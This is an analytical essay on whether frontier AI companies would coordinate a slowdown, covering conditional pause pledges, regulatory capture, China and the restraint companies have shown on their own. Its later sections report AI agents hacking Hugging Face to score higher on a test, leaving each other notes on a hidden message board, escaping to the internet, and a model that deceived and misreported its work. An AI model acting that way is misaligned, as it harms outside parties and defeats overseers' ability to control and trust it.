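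Critics also say that the people who matter most would be missing from the meeting. Zuckerberg rejects coordination, Pichai would have to approve any halt at Google, and Berkowitz writes that nobody in China is having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". But the chief executive of at least one Chinese company, Z.ai, has signed a statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute published the statement in October 2025. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight companies and found that only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. A few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. A company that is behind has more to gain when everyone stops, and Z.ai's chief executive does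 not speak for the Chinese government. Still, the signature is a reason not to assume that every Chinese developer would refuse.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposed in July an American watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. A public body could bind companies that refused to join, and it would ease the worry that an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. But the watchdog does not exist yet, and each company can keep racing while it waits for one.

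Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". He was responding to Anthropic's June proposal for a way to pause, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Three months later Musk surprisingly agreed in public with Amodei's essay, but this required no sacrifice from him, so it does not disprove Giansiracusa's prediction. Unlike the other critics here, Giansiracusa also saw little cause for concern about self-improving AI, though he said so before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

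China is a good reason for the four leaders to refuse a very long pause, but a weaker reason to refuse a short delay. By Amodei's own rule, American companies can safely slow down by as much as their lead over China. Holdouts, boards and antitrust law might all make a deal harder, but they don't explain why none of the four has at least written down the terms he would want.

### Promises that depend on somebody else

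A leader who did publish terms would run into the critics' next objection, which concerns promises to pause if others do:

1. The promise takes effect only when a condition is met.
2. The company that makes the promise chooses the condition and judges whether it has been met.
3. By the time the question arises, stopping will be expensive, and the company will probably have some reason to doubt its rivals.
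4. Nobody outside the company can overrule its judgement.
5. Therefore the company can carry on without breaking its promise, and its leaders may honestly believe that they are keeping it.

The written pledge that Lawfare attributed to a market-leading company, in which it "expects" that it would slow down if others did, comes from Anthropic. A longer excerpt in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) contains another condition. Developers must first have systems to verify that the others are slowing down and to ensure that no bad actor could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Anthropic promises to help build these systems. The condition is sensible, but no inspection can completely rule out a secret project, and the pledge as it stands leaves Anthropic to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

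In February Anthropic dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause regardless of what rivals did. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), under the revised policy Anthropic delays development only when it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. If two companies that were nearly level both adopted this rule, each could honestly conclude that the other was ahead, and then neither would slow down, however large the risk.

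Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that embedded evaluators would fix this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also points out that banks, which Amodei cites as a precedent, admit supervisors only because the government makes them.

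Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. If the industry paid evaluators the higher salary, they would depend financially on the companies they were checking. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He wants the government to set and enforce the rules.

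Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's position. In his November essay, he asks for a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, companies would no longer be the only judges of their own conditions. Karpf would probably still object to a company having so much say in its own regulation, and he thinks Amodei favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage.

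#### The campaign for conditional pledges

Some campaigners have asked for firmer conditional promises anyway. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Dazed reported that his one demand was for Hassabis to publicly agree to halt frontier development if all the other major companies in the West and China did. Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos four months later came close to meeting it. Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race, then put the same demand to the chief executive of every major developer, and about 200 people marched through San Francisco for it in July 2026. Trazzi is not satisfied with Anthropic's wording, because a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to anything.

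Even the firmer pledge would leave a large gap. If five companies each promised to pause on condition that the other four did, the pledge would bind a company only once the other four had paused. All five could carry on training without breaking it. If three paused, the other two could still carry on, because neither's condition would have been met. The pledge would help to stop one last company from spoiling a pause, but it would give no company a reason to go first.

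One way round this is a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* sets out such a pledge for researchers, who would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for a minimum number of months once enough employees at every frontier lab had signed. Signatures are easy to count, and nobody has to stop before the others have committed. Executives could use the same design, with their pledge taking effect once all five have signed. The researchers' version is only a proposal, and its first step is a survey to find out whether anyone would sign.

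The campaigners now put less weight on executives' promises. In September Stop The AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. In October it joined, as a partner, a national walkout whose organisers wanted "the people", not chief executives, to decide the future of AI (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). On the day of the walkout, protesters outside OpenAI called on Congress to act, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

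### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". They accept that its rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because, they say, it uses a reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support.

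In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The first accusation bears most directly on whether Anthropic would stop. If investors bought shares partly because they expect Claude to build better versions of itself, a limit on self-improvement would take away some of what they paid for.

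*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Giansiracusa, the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signatories do not agree on a remedy. The statement asks readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but does not ask for a pause. The long list of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but much weaker evidence that they expect commercial pressure to prevent a slowdown.

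The Race to the Top partly answers the complaint about branding, since it depends on recruits knowing Anthropic for its responsible practices. On this view, there is nothing wrong with attracting employees through a reputation for safety if the company deserves it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The signatories think the company has kept the reputation while weakening the commitments behind it.

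### What each side should expect when safety becomes expensive

The table compares Amodei's view with the two kinds of criticism. Its entries are inferences from each person's arguments, not published forecasts.

| What happens | Amodei: a careful company pulls others upward | Coxon: the leaders are sincere but trapped | Karpf: commercial ambition comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety measure costs little | The company adopts it and rivals copy it | The company adopts it | The company adopts it and advertises it |
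| A measure is expensive and rivals have not adopted it | The company accepts some loss, and some rivals follow | The company carries on, with regret | The company carries on and revises its rules |
| All major rivals verifiably stop | The company stops too | The company stops too | The company finds another unmet condition |
| Congress considers a costly law that binds everyone | The company supports it | The company supports it | The company tries to weaken it or turn it to its advantage |

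Measures that cost companies little do not help decide between these views, because all three predict that companies will adopt them. The quick spread of promises about evaluators should therefore not reassure the critics much. Short pauses are nearly as uninformative. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it released the following week. Amodei could call the halt a real sacrifice, and Karpf could say that OpenAI stopped only for as long as it could afford to.

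A much better test would be a company in the lead holding back a profitable model for months while its rivals sell theirs. Coxon and Karpf would both have trouble explaining that. If a company loosened a rule shortly before it would have had to stop, that would count against Amodei's view but fit both Coxon's and Karpf's. Lobbying is the better way to distinguish Coxon's view from Karpf's, because a leader who felt trapped by competition would have strong reason to welcome a law that also bound his rivals.

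## The opponents' view: companies should not organise a slowdown

David Sacks and other opponents think it would be wrong for AI companies to organise a slowdown even if it worked. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He suspects that leaders who welcome a law that also binds their rivals want protection from competitors rather than an escape from a dangerous race.

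Opponents raise three objections: the rules would favour the companies that helped to write them, China would take the lead, and private executives have no right to set the pace for everyone. Answering one objection does not answer the others. A slowdown that included China, for example, could still protect the leading companies from start-ups.

### Sacks's challenge

Within about a day of Amodei's September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. He accused them of asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of demanding a government approval process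 that would override product liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm its products cause.

Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow its own work, and Altman has said something similar about safety. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agree not to build something, they are competitors agreeing to limit output, which is why they want legal protection. If each decides separately, neither can be sure the other will slow down too.

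Sacks would rely on liability and market pressure to keep companies careful. This works for ordinary harm, but less well for a catastrophe, because a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and that its maker is worth $1.5 trillion:

Expected damage: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

Owners' expected loss: 1% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion

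If the model would earn $20 billion, the owners profit on average, even though the expected damage is more than twice what they earn. Product liability may also not cover accidents that happen before there is a product. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Rules that suit the companies that write them

Sacks's main accusation, made in October 2025, was that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the companies it ought to restrain.

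In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do what they can't: pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products and help fix prices. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Politicians grant such favours because a few firms each gain a lot from a rule and organise to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

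Most of the favours that Stigler said industries seek from government have a counterpart in AI. Compulsory testing could keep out new companies, and restrictions on open-weight models would suppress a cheap substitute for Claude and ChatGPT. A shared limit on progress would resemble the limits on output that cartels use to keep prices up.

Even a rule that treats every company alike can favour large ones. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, with revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, would spend 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* makes a similar point about the plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published over the summer. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, which start-ups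 and open-source developers would find much harder.

Columnists have applied the argument to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. Its main objections are to restrictions on open-source AI and to Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests. Such tests might be harder for open-weight models to pass, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, adds a financial motive: unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments make this motive believable, but they do not show that Amodei acts on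 it.

Amodei replied to such charges in August, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports him as saying that whether regulation entrenches large companies depends on what it contains. Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing, not regulation.

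Kahn himself points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But there are so few frontier developers that a rule keeping out even one or two could change the market, whereas the city could lose a few restaurants with little effect on diners.

### Mixed motives

Anthropic's proposals could be good even if its motives are suspect. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that sincere and self-interested people often back the same rule. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists are different people, but the head of an AI company could easily have both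 kinds of motive.

A promise is useful if it makes a company act more safely than it otherwise would, whatever the company's motive. Self-interest can make a promise last longer. If a reputation for caution brings Anthropic customers and recruits, a future chief executive who did not care about safety would still have a reason to protect that reputation.

Mixed motives could distort the details of the rules. The bootleggers wanted the shops closed, but they did not want people to stop drinking. A company in their position might support strict tests before anyone can sell a model but resist limits on what it does with its models internally. The exact wording of the rules a company lobbies for, such as the Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October, is therefore better evidence of its motives than its general case for regulation.

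### Testing for capture

One test is whether a company will back a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei says that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow "the very best models while not constraining those who are catching up". Suppose that the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. Without a rule, the gap stays at 20. If a law limits only the most advanced model to 5 points a month, the challenger gains 5 points on it each month:

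Time to catch up: 20 ÷ 5 = 4 months

Both models then score 120, and the leader has lost its advantage. A limit of 5 points a month on both companies would have preserved the gap. So Anthropic's version passes the test on paper, and it is the opposite of what Stigler would predict from a company with a secure lead. But the limit also applies to the challenger once it catches up, so it can't pull ahead. A leader that expected a rival to overtake it might welcome such a rule.

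A second test is whether a company will accept a limit before its rivals have to. This is close to what Sacks demands. Passing it tells us more than failing it does, since even a sincere leader may think that slowing alone is useless. Suppose that half of the companies asking for regulation mainly want safety and half mainly want protection from competitors. Suppose also that 40% of the first group would go first, but only 10% of the second:

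Chance that a company which goes first mainly wants safety: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

Chance that a company which refuses mainly wants safety: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.45) = 40%

With these invented figures, going first raises the chance from 50% to 80%, while refusing lowers it only to 40%. If Anthropic and OpenAI declined Sacks's challenge, that would be weak evidence that they want a cartel. The size of the sacrifice also matters, because a company that only wanted protection might still accept a small one, such as a two-week wait, to look sincere.

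The third test, support for rules that spare small developers, is the easiest to pass. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Amodei says that the law exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

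That is some evidence against capture, but Anthropic loses little by sparing companies too small to threaten it. It would gain most from restricting large companies and the makers of open-weight models nearly as good as Claude. Amodei says the rules should "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. A much harder test would be whether he would support a rule that let a strong, cheap, open-weight rival stay on the market.

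### Jensen Huang and the fear of losing to China

The industry's best-known opponent of a slowdown is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models. On 15 September he followed Amodei on stage at the Salesforce conference and advised companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He said that safety was the top priority but an engineering problem, and that companies did not have to choose between safety and speed. In his view, they should test a product thoroughly and release it only when they know it is safe. He thought the market already disciplined them and saw no need for new laws (정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*).

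Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since Huang may think, like Zuckerberg, that a company with a problem should slow down while the others carry on. But his position, like Sacks's, does little about accidents during testing.

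Huang has taken this disagreement to the White House, where he pressed Amodei about his predictions, according to Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since companies that train less need fewer chips, and Amodei also wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips to China. Huang's objections therefore deserve the same scrutiny for self-interest as Amodei's proposals.

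Opponents also argue that a slowdown would weaken the United States against China, whatever the motives behind it. Sacks says that a regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would make companies wait for approval of their models and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same limits. President Trump dismissed the September calls, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a more effective American slowdown would do more harm, because it would hold back only the United States.

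Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Both examples show that a country can regulate a technology and still compete, but neither involved deliberately slowing its development.

More depends on what Trump means by winning. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country that falls a few months behind has a commercial problem and can catch up. A short lead could decide the balance of power only if AI soon becomes extraordinarily powerful, and in that case losing control of it would also be extraordinarily dangerous. Anyone who believes both that the winner takes everything and that the safety fears are exaggerated must think AI will be powerful enough to dominate the world but easy for its owner to control. That could turn out to be true,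 but OpenAI's difficulty in keeping its agents inside a test environment is evidence that AI will not be easy to control.

### Why Chinese commentators call it a Cold War tactic

Amodei's critics in China have the opposite worry, that his plan would keep China behind. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

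Chinese researchers interviewed by Global Times made more specific arguments. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation, yet asks for restrictions on chips and computing power to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which extends the capture argument to international competition.

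Amodei can answer Xiang that the chip controls give American companies time to slow down safely. That is a reason for Americans to support the controls, but it gives China no reason to accept them. A country that is behind might think his proposed speed limit on AI would keep it behind, especially if it still could not buy the chips it needed to catch up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like under those conditions (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

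The reaction is weaker evidence that China would refuse every agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" but said that all parties should work together on AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster progress on a system for managing AI security risks. Even the Global Times editorial accepted that there is a risk of losing control of AI, arguing that excluding China would increase it. Much of the hostility was to the chip controls that Amodei combined with the slowdown. Washington might get further by discussing the two separately, though it would give up some bargaining power.

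### Who has the right to decide?

The last objection is that the people affected by the pace of AI progress did not choose the executives of AI companies and cannot vote them out. That pace affects when patients get new treatments and when workers lose their jobs, as well as the risk of disaster. The objection would remain even if the leaders were selfless and China had agreed to a slowdown.

OpenAI made this argument in June, the day before Anthropic proposed that companies develop a coordinated way to pause. It said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Three months later Altman endorsed pacing. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI slows only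 its own work or if governments approve any joint limit. A private agreement among the leading companies would be harder to reconcile with the June statement.

This objection also applies to racing, because companies that speed up set the pace for everyone without a vote. Coxon complained about this when he resigned. The objection is weaker against a single company that holds back its own model, since nobody has a right to a product that its maker thinks unsafe. It is strongest when several companies together withhold something that the public could otherwise have bought from one of them.

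Amodei agrees that governments should have a large role, and in November he proposed a law. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions, which act slowly, to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If Congress takes years to act and the danger is 6 to 12 months away, waiting for Congress would mean not slowing down before the danger arrives. That could justify a temporary limit, preferably one that expired on a fixed date unless elected representatives renewed it.

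A slowdown agreed between companies would be hardest to defend if the government had considered one and rejected it. Trump, an elected president, has said that he does not want a slowdown, and companies that agreed to one anyway would be overriding his policy. But in September 2026 members of Congress were asking for new AI rules, so the country's elected representatives had not agreed on a policy for the companies to override.

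## What companies have given up for safety when acting alone

Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for anyone else. Both had held things back on their own before that, and both have done so since. Some of these episodes cost the company money. In others, the company had a commercial reason to hold back, such as a shortage of computing capacity, a reputation to protect or a fear of lawsuits. Withholding a release does not by itself slow the technology down, so it also matters whether the company stopped training or internal use.

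### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more fluent text than earlier models, but published only a small version. The company said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

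OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the full GPT-2 model in 2019. It had no product to sell, the announcement brought it a lot of publicity, and it went on to develop GPT-3. The graduates' copy of GPT-2 also showed how little time a company can gain by withholding something that others can reproduce cheaply.

Anthropic probably gave up more the first time it showed restraint. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and soon had the best-known product in the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and only then explained the delay publicly.

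If Anthropic had launched its chatbot in the summer of 2022, it might hold the position ChatGPT has today. But hardly anyone knew then how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic's leaders can't have knowingly given up a market of that size. The company was also small and would have struggled to serve millions of users. The episode is good evidence that its leaders would wait when they didn't know how much they would lose, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they expected a large loss.

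### Customers that Anthropic turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operate. Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's sales were then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6% of that. The company announced the policy and could estimate the cost in advance.

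Anthropic had both safety and competitive reasons for the policy. It worried about helping China's military and about these customers using Claude's answers to train competing models. A company that cared only about its market position might have refused the business too. The policy also restricted who could buy Claude without slowing its development.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a harder test. The company won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for classified American government networks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic prohibited two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

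In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of Claude, and Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep military contractors from using Claude in defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's measures could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue later grew quickly, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's free-app chart within days of the refusal. Anthropic may have gained more business from the dispute than it lost. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, and the threats against him were specific and public.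 His refusal is the best evidence that an AI company's leader will risk a large loss over a principle.

The principle was narrow, however. Amodei had refused two uses of Claude, but Anthropic did not delay a model or stop working with the security services. By June, the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations with AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

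### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could find flaws in common software, it did not put the model on general sale. It gave a preview version to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

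Anthropic released a safer version in June, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had therefore kept Mythos off the general market for about two months by its own choice. (The government's order later in June to cut off foreign users was not Anthropic's choice.)

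Anthropic gave up most of the early sales of a model that many customers wanted. Of all the releases that companies have held back, this one comes closest to what would be the strongest evidence against the critics, a long hold on a profitable model. But the hold lasted only two months, and the chosen partners could pay to keep using the model after their credits ran out.

Fear of lawsuits alone might explain the decision. If criminals had used Claude to break into hospitals or banks in its first week on sale, Anthropic would have faced legal claims and probably new regulation. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising to the security departments of large companies. And Anthropic could keep using its models internally. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by June.

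### OpenAI's training pauses

Of the companies discussed here, only OpenAI stopped part of its training after something had gone badly wrong. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and they also hacked into Modal Labs, among others. OpenAI's staff later said at a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about.

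OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

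During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

It is less clear how much choice OpenAI had. Altman said that the breach had forced the company to pause, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack. Under its own safety framework, it then had to slow Astra's development.

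Almost any company would have shut down the runs that could reach the internet, if only to avoid committing more crimes. OpenAI had more choice about the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run, so those decisions are better evidence of what its leaders are willing to do.

#### What the summer pause cost

OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published the total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI takes in about $50 billion a year, which is more than $15 million every three hours.

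The lasting sacrifices are larger. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to watch its models for signs of dangerous behaviour, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity they watch. If somebody raises an alarm, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, research chief Mark Chen said that OpenAI had also moved 5% to 10% of its computing from training to safety.

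OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and two others who had led safety work there had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that depends on a few sought-after researchers might stop training for two weeks just to keep them.

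A shortage of computing capacity is another possible motive, though it fits September better than August. Demand was so high after the release of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing training, since it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers. But constant monitoring also uses computing capacity, so the shortage makes it a larger sacrifice.

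OpenAI paused without its closest rival, Anthropic. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*).

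Astra went on sale about a month after OpenAI said its hacking abilities might be critical, and customers wanted more of it than the company could supply. OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model ten days after it described the hold on its largest run. A leading company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, so the prisoner's dilemma is a poor excuse for refusing a short pause. Moës's warning may still be right about a six-month pause.

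In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. This time it set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also disclosed that its agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such escape since it had taken preventive measures. Pausing until safeguards are ready is a stronger commitment than pausing for a fortnight, although OpenAI alone decided whether they were ready.

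### The warnings before the attack

The strongest evidence against OpenAI is a precaution it refused. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the July attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

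This matters more than any of Altman's public statements about pacing, because the executives were deciding in private. The employees were not asking them to halt anything. Better monitoring of the tests would have taken some time and computing power. Competition may explain why the executives were in a hurry, but OpenAI could have introduced the monitoring whatever its rivals did, without an agreement with Anthropic.

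The emails are limited evidence, because the executives may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough, and the company says it takes every safety concern seriously. Altman may not have made the decision himself. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises more of the Times' report, in which employees say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. That would make him less directly to blame, but a chief executive who says safety should set the company's speed would need to know when his deputies are putting the release date ahead of safety.

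The two emails were one case among several. Outside researchers told the Times that they had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages and users' chat logs, and that the company gave this little attention at first. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Australia's government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health system.

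Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wants OpenAI's management replaced. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he blames greed and a government that did nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI's security and training were poor but that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems attacked outside computers during tests. In Anthropic's case, staff had given the models internet access by mistake.

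OpenAI therefore turned down an easy precaution before the attack and accepted much more demanding ones after it. People often behave like this, and most industries become safer by learning from accidents. But when a technology could cause a catastrophe, a leader who waits for an accident before stopping may stop too late. The Hugging Face attack was a fairly harmless warning, and the next one may do much more damage.

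### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but cancelled the launch on 28 September after internal tests. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks or for telling users about its work.

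The new model was also less lazy and more persistent than the old one. Customers would pay for these improvements, but they are hard to separate from the fault. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will sometimes look for a way around it, even if the obstacle is a security barrier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent in this way. So OpenAI may have had to give up some usefulness to make the model safer, at least until it found a way to train for both.

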